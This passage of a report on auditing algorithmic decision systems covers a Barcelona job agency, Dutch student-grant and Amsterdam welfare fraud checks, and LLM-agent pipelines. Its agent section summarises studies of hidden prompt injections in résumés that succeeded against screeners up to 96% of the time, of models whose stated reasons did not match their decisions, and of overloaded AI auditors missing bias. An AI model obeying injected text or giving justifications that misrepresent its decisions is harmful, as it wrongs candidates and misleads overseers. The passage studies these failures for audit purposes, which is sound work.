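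One analyst interprets the vacancy, writes the search and reviews the results without a written protocol. The search software, TalentClue, lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age. According to Barcelona Activa's *Access to job offers*, the agency does not handle vacancies with such criteria unless a subsidy requires them, such as one for hiring workers under 30. Nobody logs which filters analysts use, so neither the agency nor an auditor can check whether they follow this rule.

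### Eticas's method

The audit began with a map of possible risks, based on *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), an open classification that Eticas describes as a work in progress. The taxonomy has twelve categories, including privacy, security and governance. The funding conditions restricted the audit to bias and fairness. Galdón-Clavell flagged privacy and governance as risks to follow up but did not measure them.

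The measurements came in three phases. The "pre-processing" phase compared the candidates with Barcelona's labour force. The "in-processing" phase calculated impact ratios between one status and the next, first for everyone and then within sectors, salary bands, contract types, education levels and age groups. The "post-processing" phase repeated the shortlisting comparison for each year. (In machine learning these terms usually refer to corrections made before, during and after training, but Eticas had no access to TalentClue's training.)

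Galdón-Clavell preferred separate comparisons to a regression because people without statistical training can read them and because the data had few variables to adjust for. However, each comparison holds only one or two factors constant.

### Who is in the data

Women account for 51.5% of the entries. They seem slightly overrepresented compared with Barcelona's labour force, which is 47.6% women, but underrepresented compared with the people who used any of Barcelona Activa's services in 2021. The agency's *Dossier de premsa 2022* reports that about 58% of those users were women. People looking for work would be a better benchmark for a job service, but neither figure measures that group specifically.

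The dataset has no entries for people aged 55 and over, although they make up 15.6% of the labour force, which would correspond to about 77,000 entries. Galdón-Clavell offers three possible explanations: older people did not register, employers or analysts excluded them, or someone removed them when truncating or cleaning the data.

The last explanation seems the most likely. Discrimination doesn't usually exclude everyone in a group. It would probably also affect people in their early fifties, yet candidates aged 46–55 had the highest shortlisting rate of any age group. The agency's press dossier also lists "senior" talent as a municipal priority. The agency could settle this by counting the birth years in its original database. Until it does, the figure is evidence of a data problem rather than a ban on older workers.

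Missing gender data is another problem. The paper reports that 24% of records lack gender, which would leave about 378,000 entries with a recorded gender. But it also counts more than 240,000 men and more than 240,000 women, over 480,000 in total, so the two figures cannot describe the same set of entries. If 24% of the entries do lack gender, the ratios could shift considerably, depending on how often analysts shortlisted those candidates.

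### Who gets onto a shortlist

The clearest disparities are at the shortlisting stage:

| Entries compared | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
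| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

The ratios for mid-salary jobs, full-time jobs and candidates aged 46–55 fall below the four-fifths threshold. The salary and contract results may largely reflect the same disparity, since part-time jobs pay less and many probably fall into the lowest salary band. The gender gap varies irregularly with age, although Galdón-Clavell writes that it widens. The ratio is 0.94 for the youngest group, 0.87 for ages 26–35 and 0.93 for ages 36–45.

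The salary results also leave out many entries. Analysts shortlisted 11.89% of men overall, but no more than 9.45% in any salary band. An overall rate cannot be higher than the rate in every group, so some entries must fall outside the three bands, presumably because their vacancies had no recorded salary, and men must have been shortlisted at a higher rate there than in any band. The paper does not give women's rate for those entries.

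Within sectors, the largest change was in real estate and architecture, where women were 27.0% of matched candidates and 14.6% of shortlisted ones. This implies an impact ratio of:

*(14.6 ÷ 27.0) ÷ (85.4 ÷ 73.0) = 0.46*

Women's share also fell significantly in industry and metallurgy, energy, and logistics and trading. In healthcare it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. The same calculation gives men in healthcare a ratio of 0.78, also below four-fifths, although the paper presents the result only as a gain for women. Women's share did not change significantly in the other 15 sectors.

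The vacancies matched to women also had a lower average minimum salary, at €16,492 compared with €17,639 for men. Women's average was lower in 15 of 20 sectors, significantly so in 12, and the gap reached €2,012 in internet and technology. Differences between sectors therefore cannot explain the whole gap, but differences in working hours or type of job within a sector might, because the comparison does not adjust for them. A technology company, for example, employs both receptionists and programmers.

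Education may explain some of the gender gap in shortlisting. Analysts shortlisted candidates with degrees or higher vocational training 40–42% less often than high school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level work. Women made up 58–62% of several of the more educated groups but only 37% of candidates with a secondary certificate, so a preference for less educated candidates would disadvantage women even if analysts ignored sex. The paper does not report whether the gender gap persists among candidates with the same education.

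Nearly all the main differences have p-values below 0.001, but these overstate the strength of the evidence because the tests treat every entry as independent. One candidate can appear for many vacancies, and one analyst can handle many shortlists. The paper does not report how many different people the entries represent.

### Non-binary and foreign candidates

The dataset has 285 entries for candidates who registered as non-binary or "other". Analysts shortlisted ten of them (3.51%), compared with 11.89% of entries for men, a ratio of 0.295. Galdón-Clavell calls this result only indicative because the group is small. The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance if the entries belong to 285 different people, but that conclusion is much less certain if they belong to a few dozen.

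The paper also reports that no non-binary candidate was forwarded to an employer. This adds little, because forwarding was rare for everyone. At the rate for Spanish candidates, 0.518%, 285 entries would yield about 1.5 forwarded candidates on average, and the chance of none would be more than one in five.

The service shortlisted 10.27% of Spanish candidates, compared with 5.80% of candidates from other EU countries and 6.48% of those from outside the EU. The ratios to the Spanish rate are 0.565 and 0.631, and they fall to 0.386 and 0.149 at the forwarding step. Language skills or unrecognised foreign qualifications might explain part of these gaps. Country of origin is missing from 14.5% of records.

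Readers also cannot tell how much data supports the non-EU result, the most extreme ratio in the audit. The paper gives the group's size as 242 and its forwarding rate as 0.077%, but forwarding just one person out of 242 would give a rate of 0.41%. The 242 must therefore count something other than the entries used to calculate the rate.

### Would an aggregate audit have found nothing?

Women make up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of hired candidates, a difference that is not statistically significant. Galdón-Clavell argues that auditors who made only this comparison, such as those working under New York City's bias audit law, would have declared the system non-discriminatory. She calls this a "model-output audit" and lists five disparities it would miss: the mid-salary and full-time ratios, the salary gaps within sectors, the ratio for women aged 46–55 and the absence of people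 over 55.

She is right about that comparison, since the two percentages give an impact ratio of 0.93, well above 0.80. But the comparison runs from registration to hiring, so it covers the analysts' and employers' decisions as well as the model's. An audit of TalentClue's output alone would compare the candidates it returned with those it left out, and nobody recorded the second group. The Barcelona data therefore show how much an average over a whole pipeline can hide, but not how much an audit of the model would have missed.

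An aggregate check of shortlists instead of hires would have found a problem, without dividing the candidates by salary, age or sector. In 2017, the overall shortlisting rate was about 18%, and the gap between men and women was about 6.5 percentage points. If the groups were of similar size, the rate was roughly 21.3% for men and 14.8% for women, a ratio of 0.69. Any table of candidates by age would also have shown that over-55s were missing, without a pipeline audit.

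By 2022, the gap had narrowed to about 1.3 points, but the overall shortlisting rate had also halved, to about 9%. If the ratio had stayed at 0.69, that drop alone would have cut the gap to about 3.2 points. The ratio rose to about 0.87, so women's relative position also improved, and shortlisting in 2022 would have passed an aggregate check. The starting point is uncertain because the data begin in September 2017 and the first "year" covers only four months.

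Galdón-Clavell cannot tell whether the agency became fairer or the mix of candidates and vacancies changed. She argues that the trend shows a need for continuous monitoring, with support from independent evaluation providers. The ratios moved enough to make that inference reasonable, but Eticas could profit from such monitoring.

### How the hires were counted

The finding of overall parity depends on the hires, which are the weakest part of the data. According to the paper, the agency does not systematically collect outcomes after the shortlist, and the data do not capture employers' decisions. Yet the dataset includes a "hired" status, and the paper does not explain who entered it or how many entries have it.

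Employers may have reported some of their hires. Barcelona Activa's *Protocol for job offer management* requires employers to report the outcome of each selection and allows the agency to refuse their new vacancies for three months if they don't. The protocol quotes the 2024 minimum wage and postdates the audited period, so it does not show what employers had to do then.

Incomplete reports can make hiring look more equal than it is. Suppose employers hired 1,000 men and 900 women but reported 50% of the men and 55% of the women. The agency would record 500 men and 495 women. The paper contains no evidence that this happened, but it doesn't rule it out.

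The drop in candidates before hiring is also puzzling. The agency is supposed to send its shortlists to employers. Analysts shortlisted 10.27% of Spanish candidates, but the data show only 0.518% as forwarded, about one in twenty of those shortlisted. Either the agency never forwarded most shortlisted candidates, or staff rarely recorded doing so.

If the forwarding figures are complete, at most about 2,600 of the 497,000 entries reached an employer, and the number of hires is probably smaller. Even with 2,600 hires, a gap as large as the one between 51.5% and 49.8% would occur by chance about one time in twelve. The lack of statistical significance is therefore weak evidence that men and women had equal chances.

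The overall ratio of 0.93 is also higher than the shortlisting ratio in either 2017 or 2022. If the years in between were similar, shortlisted women were recorded as hired more often than shortlisted men. Employers may have preferred these women, the women may have been stronger candidates because they had passed a harsher selection, or hires may have been recorded unevenly.

### Candidates' own choices

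At least some candidates chose their vacancies, contrary to Galdón-Clavell's argument that preferences cannot explain the full-time gap because analysts decide which vacancies to match candidates to. Barcelona Activa's *Direcció àrea RRPP, Protocol i Hospitality* (2022), a vacancy notice for a full-time head of public relations, gives candidates a TalentClue link and warns that the agency will consider only applications that arrive through it. The notice dates from July 2022, within the audited period. It also uses the Catalan word for "register" to mean applying for the job, so "registered" in the dataset may sometimes mean "applied".

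Candidates can also drop out, and Barcelona Activa explains on its 2023 page for job seekers that people who reject an offer are "discarded" from that selection process. If the agency's database used the word in the same way, the discard rates of 35.4% for men, 36.9% for women and 51.9% for non-binary candidates include both people whom analysts rejected and people who declined an offer. These rates are inconsistent with the paper's highest discard rate for any age group, about 13%, unless that figure was calculated differently. If women declined full-time jobs more often than men, their shortlisting rate would be lower without any decision by an analyst. The reasons for declining could also matter, for example if employers offered hours that people with children could not work.

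### Records that would locate the cause

The paper names three possible sources for the disparities: the mix of candidates, TalentClue's filtering and the analysts' discretion. It concludes that the data cannot separate them. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women are suitable for a set of full-time vacancies, and that the shortlists contain 100 men and 76 women. This could happen in at least two ways:

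| | TalentClue returns | Analysts shortlist | Ratio at search | Ratio at review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search disadvantages women | 500 men, 380 women | 100 men, 76 women | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Review disadvantages women | 500 men, 500 women | 100 men, 76 women | 1.00 | 0.76 |

In the first case, the vendor may have to change its ranking, or the analysts may have to change their search terms. In the second, the agency has to change how analysts review profiles. To tell which case applies, an auditor would need to know how many suitable men and women were in the database at the time of each search and how many TalentClue returned. Judging suitability requires data on qualifications, skills and experience, none of which the dataset contains.

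Several other records would narrow the cause further:

- a definition of each status, with the date on which an entry reached it;
- whether the candidate applied or an analyst found them;
- the keywords, filters and sort order of every search;
- a code for the analyst, so that an auditor can compare analysts who handle similar vacancies;
- the reason for each discard, with refusals by candidates kept separate;
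- the employer's decision on every person forwarded.

Most of these records would take little effort to keep, because the software already handles the information when an analyst runs a search or changes a status. Galdón-Clavell recommends that organisations like the agency document their search terms, use standard names for occupations and train analysts on their duty not to discriminate. She also wants public bodies to get access to a vendor's documentation and evaluation results before they deploy a tool, since they have less leverage afterwards.

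An experiment could answer part of the question without the vendor's help. Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) includes methods, such as test accounts and comparisons of outputs, for auditing systems whose owners do not cooperate. The agency could create pairs of invented profiles that differ only in sex, run the searches an analyst would run, and compare where each profile appears in the results. It could then test analysts' judgement separately from the search by giving them matched profiles to review.

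Any new records would also have to cover a stage added after the audited period. In April 2025, Barcelona City Council launched an employment website for the agency with an AI assistant that interprets users' skills and interests and suggests jobs. If the assistant suggests lower-paid jobs to women, the disparity will arise before anyone applies, so records that start with the application will not include it.

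## Auditing fraud checks on student grants and welfare in the Netherlands

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, ran a check to find students who claimed a grant for living away from home but did not live at the address they gave. Auditors of this check obtained figures by students' origin for nearly every stage, from the first risk score to the student's objection, whereas Barcelona's auditor had no counts for several stages.

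In June 2023, journalists reported that 367 of the 376 students whom lawyers had represented in these cases had a migration background. DUO then commissioned Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, to look for bias, making this a second-party audit. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) covers the risk profile and the procedures around it. Three months later, *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) added data on students' origin.

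DUO does not record origin, so it sent its files to the national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands. The office matched them with countries of birth and returned totals for 1,401 groups, rounded to the nearest ten. The auditors never saw an individual student's origin.

### From risk score to home visit

A fixed formula, with no machine learning, gave each student a score:

*risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment for mismatched age records)*

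Distance here is between the student's address and the parents' address. Younger students and those living closer to their parents generally got more points. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) includes the full scoring table. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. Before the adjustment for education level, a 21-year-old living 3 km from her parents scored 65. The adjustment raised her score to 78 if she attended the lowest level of vocational education (a factor of 1.2) and lowered it to 52 if she attended university (a factor of 0.8).

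Following written instructions, staff then worked down regional lists in order of score and chose students to check. Outside inspectors visited the students' homes. DUO then decided whether each student had misused the grant, and the student could object.

Little evidence supported the formula. DataGuidance, a legal information service, reports that the Dutch data protection authority traced the criteria to "experience and common sense". Algorithm Audit tested them on students whom DUO had checked at random, 387 in 2014 and 293 in 2017. It found that some distances were consistently linked with misuse, but age and education were not. The random checks found misuse in fewer than 4% of cases, about 14 students in 2014 and 11 in 2017, which is too few for fine comparisons.

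The full process found misuse in 38.9% of selected cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, so it was far more efficient than random checks. But these figures do not separate the formula's contribution from the staff's.

Students' distance from their parents also counted twice. Students who shared a postcode with their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit. Algorithm Audit thinks the likely cause is that staff had instructions to look for students living near their parents. It recommends against using the same criterion at more than one stage.

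### Group rates at each stage

The table shows the share of students at each stage who were born outside Europe or had a parent who was. Each ratio divides their chance of getting from the start of the pipeline to that stage by the same chance for students of Dutch origin. A ratio above 1 is a disadvantage because selection leads to an investigation.

| Stage | 2014: students | Non-European background | Ratio | 2019: students | Non-European background | Ratio |
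|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All grant recipients | 248,650 | 22.0% | – | 50,230 | about 39% | – |
| High risk score | 42,800 | 36.0% | 2.0 | 14,850 | 37.7% | 0.9 |
| Selected and visited | 2,810 | 63.2% | 6.2 | 740 | 69.1% | 3.6 |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% | 3.0 | 410 | 59.1% | – |
| Misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% | – | 330 | 75.8% | – |
| Objected (whole calendar year) | 1,290 | 85.2% | – | 280 | 79.3% | – |

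Other figures from Algorithm Audit for 2014 add up to about 3,180 selected students. The smaller total of 2,810 is probably the number of students whose visits produced a result, because the 39% hit rate in the first report matches 1,240 findings out of 3,180 students.

The formula created a disparity in 2014 because education and distance were proxies for origin. About 63% of students at the lowest vocational level had a non-European background, compared with 13% at university. Age partly offset the disparity, since these students were older on average.

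Staff selection then made the disparity much larger. Among high-risk students, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. Multiplying this by the formula's ratio of 2.0 gives a ratio of about 11 for the high-risk route. The overall ratio was lower, at 6.2, because staff also selected some low-risk and unscored students, among whom the disparity was smaller.

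Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. The disparity at this stage may have come from the instructions, which excluded student houses from visits and directed attention to students registered with relatives, but the audit did not cover how it arose.

An audit of the formula alone would have missed the problem in 2019, when students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as everyone else to be rated high risk. About two-fifths of them had no score that year, usually because DUO did not know where their parents lived, and unscored students did not count as high risk. Among students with a score, those with a non-European background were about 1.4 times as likely as everyone else to be rated high risk.

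The results of the home visits are harder to interpret. In 2014, DUO found misuse in about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background and 17% of visits to other students. In 2019, the figures were about 51% and 32%. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings against students with a non-European background mostly to excessive checking. More checking explains the higher number of findings, but not why a larger share of visits found misuse. Misuse may have been more common among the students selected from this group, or inspectors and officials may have judged their homes differently. Algorithm Audit could not test for bias in the visits, and the random samples were too small to compare the groups' rates of misuse.

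DUO upheld objections equally often regardless of the student's origin. This comparison covers only students who objected, so it does not establish that DUO's original findings were equally accurate for each group.

### Clustering without group labels

Most organisations cannot get totals by origin from a statistics office. Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, used the DUO case to test a tool for auditors who have no group labels. It works in four steps:

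1. Put everyone in one cluster and give each person a value, here 1 for high risk and 0 otherwise.
2. Choose the cluster in which these values vary most.
3. Split it in two with k-modes, a method that groups people who have the most categories in common, such as education level and age band.
4. Keep the split if both new clusters are large enough, then return to step 2, trying each cluster only once.

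The tool searches for clusters with different rates, so testing them on the same data could produce false alarms. Holstege and colleagues therefore formed the clusters from 80% of the students and tested them on the other 20%, with a Bonferroni correction. They left out students with no score.

| Cluster | Students | High risk | Estimated non-European background | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
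| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students living far from their parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Students in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | Vocational students living near their parents |

The clusters match the disparity by origin, but this was an easy test because the tool received the same three characteristics that the formula used, so it largely reproduced the formula. The scoring table already showed that vocational students living near their parents got high scores. The researchers still needed the data from Statistics Netherlands to learn that many of these students had a non-European background.

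The result also depends on the settings. In an earlier run, described in the addendum, the high-risk cluster contained only students at the upper vocational levels, so it left out the lowest level, which had the highest share of students with a non-European background. Both runs examined the risk scores, but the larger disparity arose when staff chose whom to check.

The tool might be more useful for a model that is too complex to read. Holstege and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for human experts and acknowledge that it cannot establish discrimination by itself.

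### Repayments to students

On 1 March 2024, the education minister and DUO's director-general apologised for indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The first audit report went to parliament the same day, but the data on origin did not arrive until May.

According to Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*, a Dutch court ruled in October 2024 that evidence from such a process was invalid. The next month, the government decided to reverse all financial measures that DUO had taken under the risk-based process between 2012 and June 2023. The Dutch Ministry of Education explained in a 2026 letter that DUO had based its decisions on unlawfully obtained information. Students therefore get their money back whatever their origin, and nobody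 has to determine which findings of misuse were correct.

Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025) puts the expected cost at €61 million. About 10,000 students would receive a total of €47 million, or roughly €4,700 each, and administration would cost €14 million. DUO began the first revisions under this decision in September 2025. According to the parliamentary motion *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (Boomsma, 2026), the government also plans to pay €2,000 in damages to students whom DUO fined.

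DUO and the ministry are working on a new procedure for checking these grants. A state commission has advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services altogether, as reported in Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

DUO's auditors found no sign that the agency had ever tested its profile for indirect discrimination. Amsterdam's welfare department, by contrast, tested its Smart Check model before using it on live applications. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* uses the city's code, documents and results to describe what happened.

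Smart Check replaced the first screening by staff. It scored each application using 15 characteristics, which did not include gender or ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could request bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city trained Smart Check on past investigations, in which staff had not always applied the label "worth investigating" consistently.

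The original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch citizens depended on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

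Non-Dutch applicants did worse than Dutch applicants on the first three measures but better on the last. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also relatively easy to calculate, since auditors only need to check the applications the model flagged.

Before launch, the city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The existing selection process, carried out by staff, had different biases. It wrongly selected women more often than men, and appeared to wrongly select non-Dutch applicants slightly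 less often than Dutch ones.

The city then changed the weights of past cases and retrained the model. Cases worth investigating counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. For cases not worth investigating, the city did the opposite. The reweighting nearly eliminated the gap in the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, but it widened the gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents and other applicants.

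When groups differ in the share of cases that deserve investigation, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise every measure at once. But a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

Lighthouse reports that the live pilot ran from June to August 2023, but the City of Amsterdam's algorithm register lists it as April to July. The retrained model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, but the chance that an investigation was warranted hardly changed. The city shelved the project in November 2023 after missing its goals for both fairness and efficiency.

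Lighthouse suspects the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, but staff had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of investigations, but the reversal of the bias remains unexplained. It may partly reflect chance or differences between the applicants in the two periods. Because the model completely replaced staff screening, the city had no comparison group. It could have created one by randomly assigning some applications to staff.

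### How a public audit office works

The Netherlands Court of Audit examines how ministries and agencies carry out policy and makes recommendations to ministers and parliament. It can therefore compare many systems, whereas the DUO and Amsterdam audits each covered one. In 2021 the government had no common basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court developed some in consultation with government organisations. In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Court concluded that the government paid attention to privacy but took little account of ethics.

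The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) applied these requirements. The Court chose algorithms in current use that had a large effect on citizens or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use. It also wanted a range of policy areas and included simple and complex systems, from one that sends traffic fines to the right address to one that helps award housing benefits.

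Only three of the nine organisations met all the basic requirements. At the other six, managers did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Three of these six had further failings. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias. The migration directorate and the identity data office had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity data office also could not verify that its software judged passport photographs correctly.

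These findings mostly concern safeguards. An agency could fail because of poor access controls even if its algorithm treated every group equally, and it could check regularly for bias and still have unequal results. But the requirement to check for bias would have exposed a gap at DUO years before anyone had data on students' origin.

The Court also warned about the effects of withdrawing an algorithm. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

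The minister responsible for digitisation promised to work with the agencies on the failings. The Netherlands Court of Audit's later survey, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), found that 70 organisations had used or were using 433 AI systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5% appeared in the public algorithm register. The survey covers different systems, so it doesn't show whether the six agencies fixed their problems, but it suggests that the wider government had not adopted the Court's approach.

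### Access and consequences

| Audit | What auditors could see | What they could not establish | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Audit on DUO | Rules, instructions, random samples, totals by origin | Why staff selected more students with a non-European background, and whether visits were fair | Apologies, then repayments after a court ruling |
| Lighthouse on Smart Check | Code, documents, totals calculated by the city | Whether the city's totals were correct | Public scrutiny of a project the city had already stopped |
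| Court of Audit on nine algorithms | Agencies' safeguards and division of responsibilities | How often each system wrongly disadvantaged particular groups | A promise to correct the failings |

Lighthouse could not legally receive individual records, so its journalists designed tests and the city ran them. The city returned counts of correct and incorrect predictions for eight demographic groupings, before and after the retraining. Lighthouse saw no sign of manipulation, but the city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data, and some results differed from its earlier bias report. A similar arrangement would be more reliable if an independent body held the records and ran the tests, as Statistics Netherlands did for DUO.

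Amsterdam's own audit led most directly to a system being stopped. The city had set goals for fairness and efficiency in advance, measured the pilot against them, and had the authority to end it. DUO's outside auditors had more detailed evidence about each stage, but they began work only after the process had run for more than ten years.

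## Pipelines built from language models and agents

The Dutch systems passed scores and ranked lists from one stage to the next. Newer pipelines may consist mostly of language models that pass each other text. In the hiring pipeline, for example, one model could summarise each CV, a second could recommend candidates from the summaries, and a third could check the recommendations before a recruiter saw them. Developers usually call these models "agents" when they carry out a task over several steps or use tools such as databases. An auditor can still calculate selection rates if somebody records each stage's decisions, but cannot use those rates to explain some of the ways these pipelines fail.

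### Text, shared models and varying answers

A summary can omit an important qualification, and the next agent cannot detect the omission. Text can also contain instructions. For *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb built a résumé screener and tested it with four language models. Without safeguards, requests hidden in a résumé succeeded up to about 96% of the time. Marking the résumé as evidence and stating who could change the rules reduced this to below 6%. The models' stated reasons often did not match their decisions, so a written justification is weak evidence of why a stage made its decision.

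A language model can give different answers to the same input. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict. Setting the models to choose the most likely wording reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-trial majority verdict 95% of the time. The paired answers were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts on clearer cases would probably vary less.

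One model often fills several roles in a pipeline, so the stages are likely to share errors. Using different models may not solve this. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

A model may also be a poor reviewer. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each of which built on the agent's earlier work. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. A request that followed an unnoticed mistake failed about twice as often as one that followed correct work. Models that reviewed finished code judged it correctly 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Hidden tests showed which code was correct, but a hiring pipeline rarely has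 an equivalent.

### A triage decision split among nine agents

Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, simulated a disaster in which patients compete for scarce hospital beds. The simulation had two versions, which handled the same cases. In one, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, assessed each patient, allocated the bed and audited its own decision in a single step. In the other, nine copies of the model divided the work, with four assessing patients, three allocating beds and two auditing the decisions.

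Every patient had a twin with the same condition and a case description that differed in only one attribute, such as nationality, religion, body type or brand of phone. A pair counted as biased if the twins had different outcomes. Arslan varied three pressures: whether arrivals were steady or rising, whether there were five or eight beds, and whether the auditors could review one decision per time step or effectively all of them. Running each combination 12 times with each version gave 192 runs and 2,304 pairs.

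Splitting the decision among nine agents did not measurably change the amount of bias. The single model treated 79 of 1,152 pairs unequally (6.9%), and the nine agents treated 70 unequally (6.1%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.2 percentage points in the single model's favour to 2.8 in the nine agents' favour.

The auditors' capacity had a much larger effect on whether anyone noticed the bias. Arslan reports percentages for the nine-agent version, and the counts in this table are the ones that fit them:

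| Audit capacity | Biased pairs | Reviewed | Caught, of those reviewed | Never detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectively unlimited | 38 | 38 (100%) | 31 (82%) | 7 (18%) |
| One review per step, in order of arrival | 32 | 21 (66%) | 18 (86%) | 14 (44%) |
| One review per step, riskiest first | 24 | 22 (92%) | 19 (86%) | 5 (21%) |

In the first two rows, 21 of 70 biased pairs (30%) went undetected. Overloaded auditors missed more bias because they never reached some cases. They judged the cases they did review about as well as before, although the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate change.

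For the last row, Arslan reran the overloaded cases with a different queue, which first showed auditors refusals and decisions whose stated reasons mentioned a protected attribute. The increase in coverage was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the drop in undetected bias was not (p = 0.092).

Splitting the decision made bias easier to find, provided the auditors reached the case. The single model flagged fewer than 1% of its own decisions under each of five rules, covering discrimination, invented facts, misuse of beds, unnecessary sharing of personal details and traceability. Separate auditors flagged 7% to 62%, depending on the rule. But Arslan does not report how many of these flags were wrong, and an auditor that flags most decisions will also catch most of the biased ones.

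Some of the measured bias may be noise, because the model's answers also vary by chance. Arslan attributes any difference between twins to the altered attribute alone. In Yagubyan's tests, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts differed from its majority verdict, about twice the share of pairs that Arslan counted as biased. The tasks were different, so the figures are not directly comparable. Arslan reports no pairs of identical patients, which would have measured the noise.

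### When a reviewer gets poor evidence

A reviewer that checks every case can still fail if the evidence has deteriorated before reaching it. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, tested this with 60 cases based on complaints to the US consumer finance regulator. The language model GLM-5.2 made a decision, audited it and then handled the escalation, the stage meant to resolve any problem. Each case had four versions: a clean one, one compressed so that details were lost, one with required items missing and one with conflicting information.

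| Damaged evidence | Audits in a readable format | Noticed the damage | Gave false assurance | Recovered at escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 48 of 60 | 48 of 48 | 3 of 48 (6.3%) | 0 of 43 |
| Items missing | 41 of 60 | 41 of 41 | 2 of 41 (4.9%) | 0 of 32 |
| Conflicting | 52 of 59 | 52 of 52 | 1 of 52 (1.9%) | 0 of 37 |

All 141 readable audits noted the damage, but six also gave false assurance about the case. The software could not read the format of another 38 audits, so an automated pipeline might have received no warning from them. Checking the format alone would have been misleading, because 52% of audits of clean evidence were readable, compared with 68–88% of audits of damaged evidence.

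The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because all these indicators came from the model's own outputs and no person checked them independently. The damage also seems to have been easy to recognise, since at all three stages every readable output approved the clean evidence and none approved the damaged evidence. The zero recovery rate is unsurprising because Rahman did not test an escalation stage that could retrieve missing documents or consult a person. Without either option, declining to decide may be the best response. The study covers one model and one run.

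Earlier agents' conclusions can also mislead reviewers. In *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026), six agents each handled one step of a simulated supply chain and filed a report, which could name the step where the agent suspected a fault had begun. A separate model then tried to locate a planted fault. In one set of cases where no agent had named the right step, the model found it 4.1% of the time when given the reports and 60.3% when given the original documents.

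When the agents' suspicions were wrong, deleting only those suspicions from the reports raised the auditor's accuracy from 4.1% to 45.2%. But when an agent had named the right step, the deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. Two stronger models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, also did better without the incorrect suspicions. Arslan proposes storing observations and conclusions in separate fields so that an organisation can withhold the conclusions from its auditor.

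### Bias injected at one agent

*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) studies how bias spreads between agents. Five copies of one model discussed whether a person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend or would return to hospital. The researchers replaced selected agents' answers with "true" for every man and "false" for every woman, each with an openly sexist reason. They then compared the other agents' answers with those from runs in which no answers were replaced.

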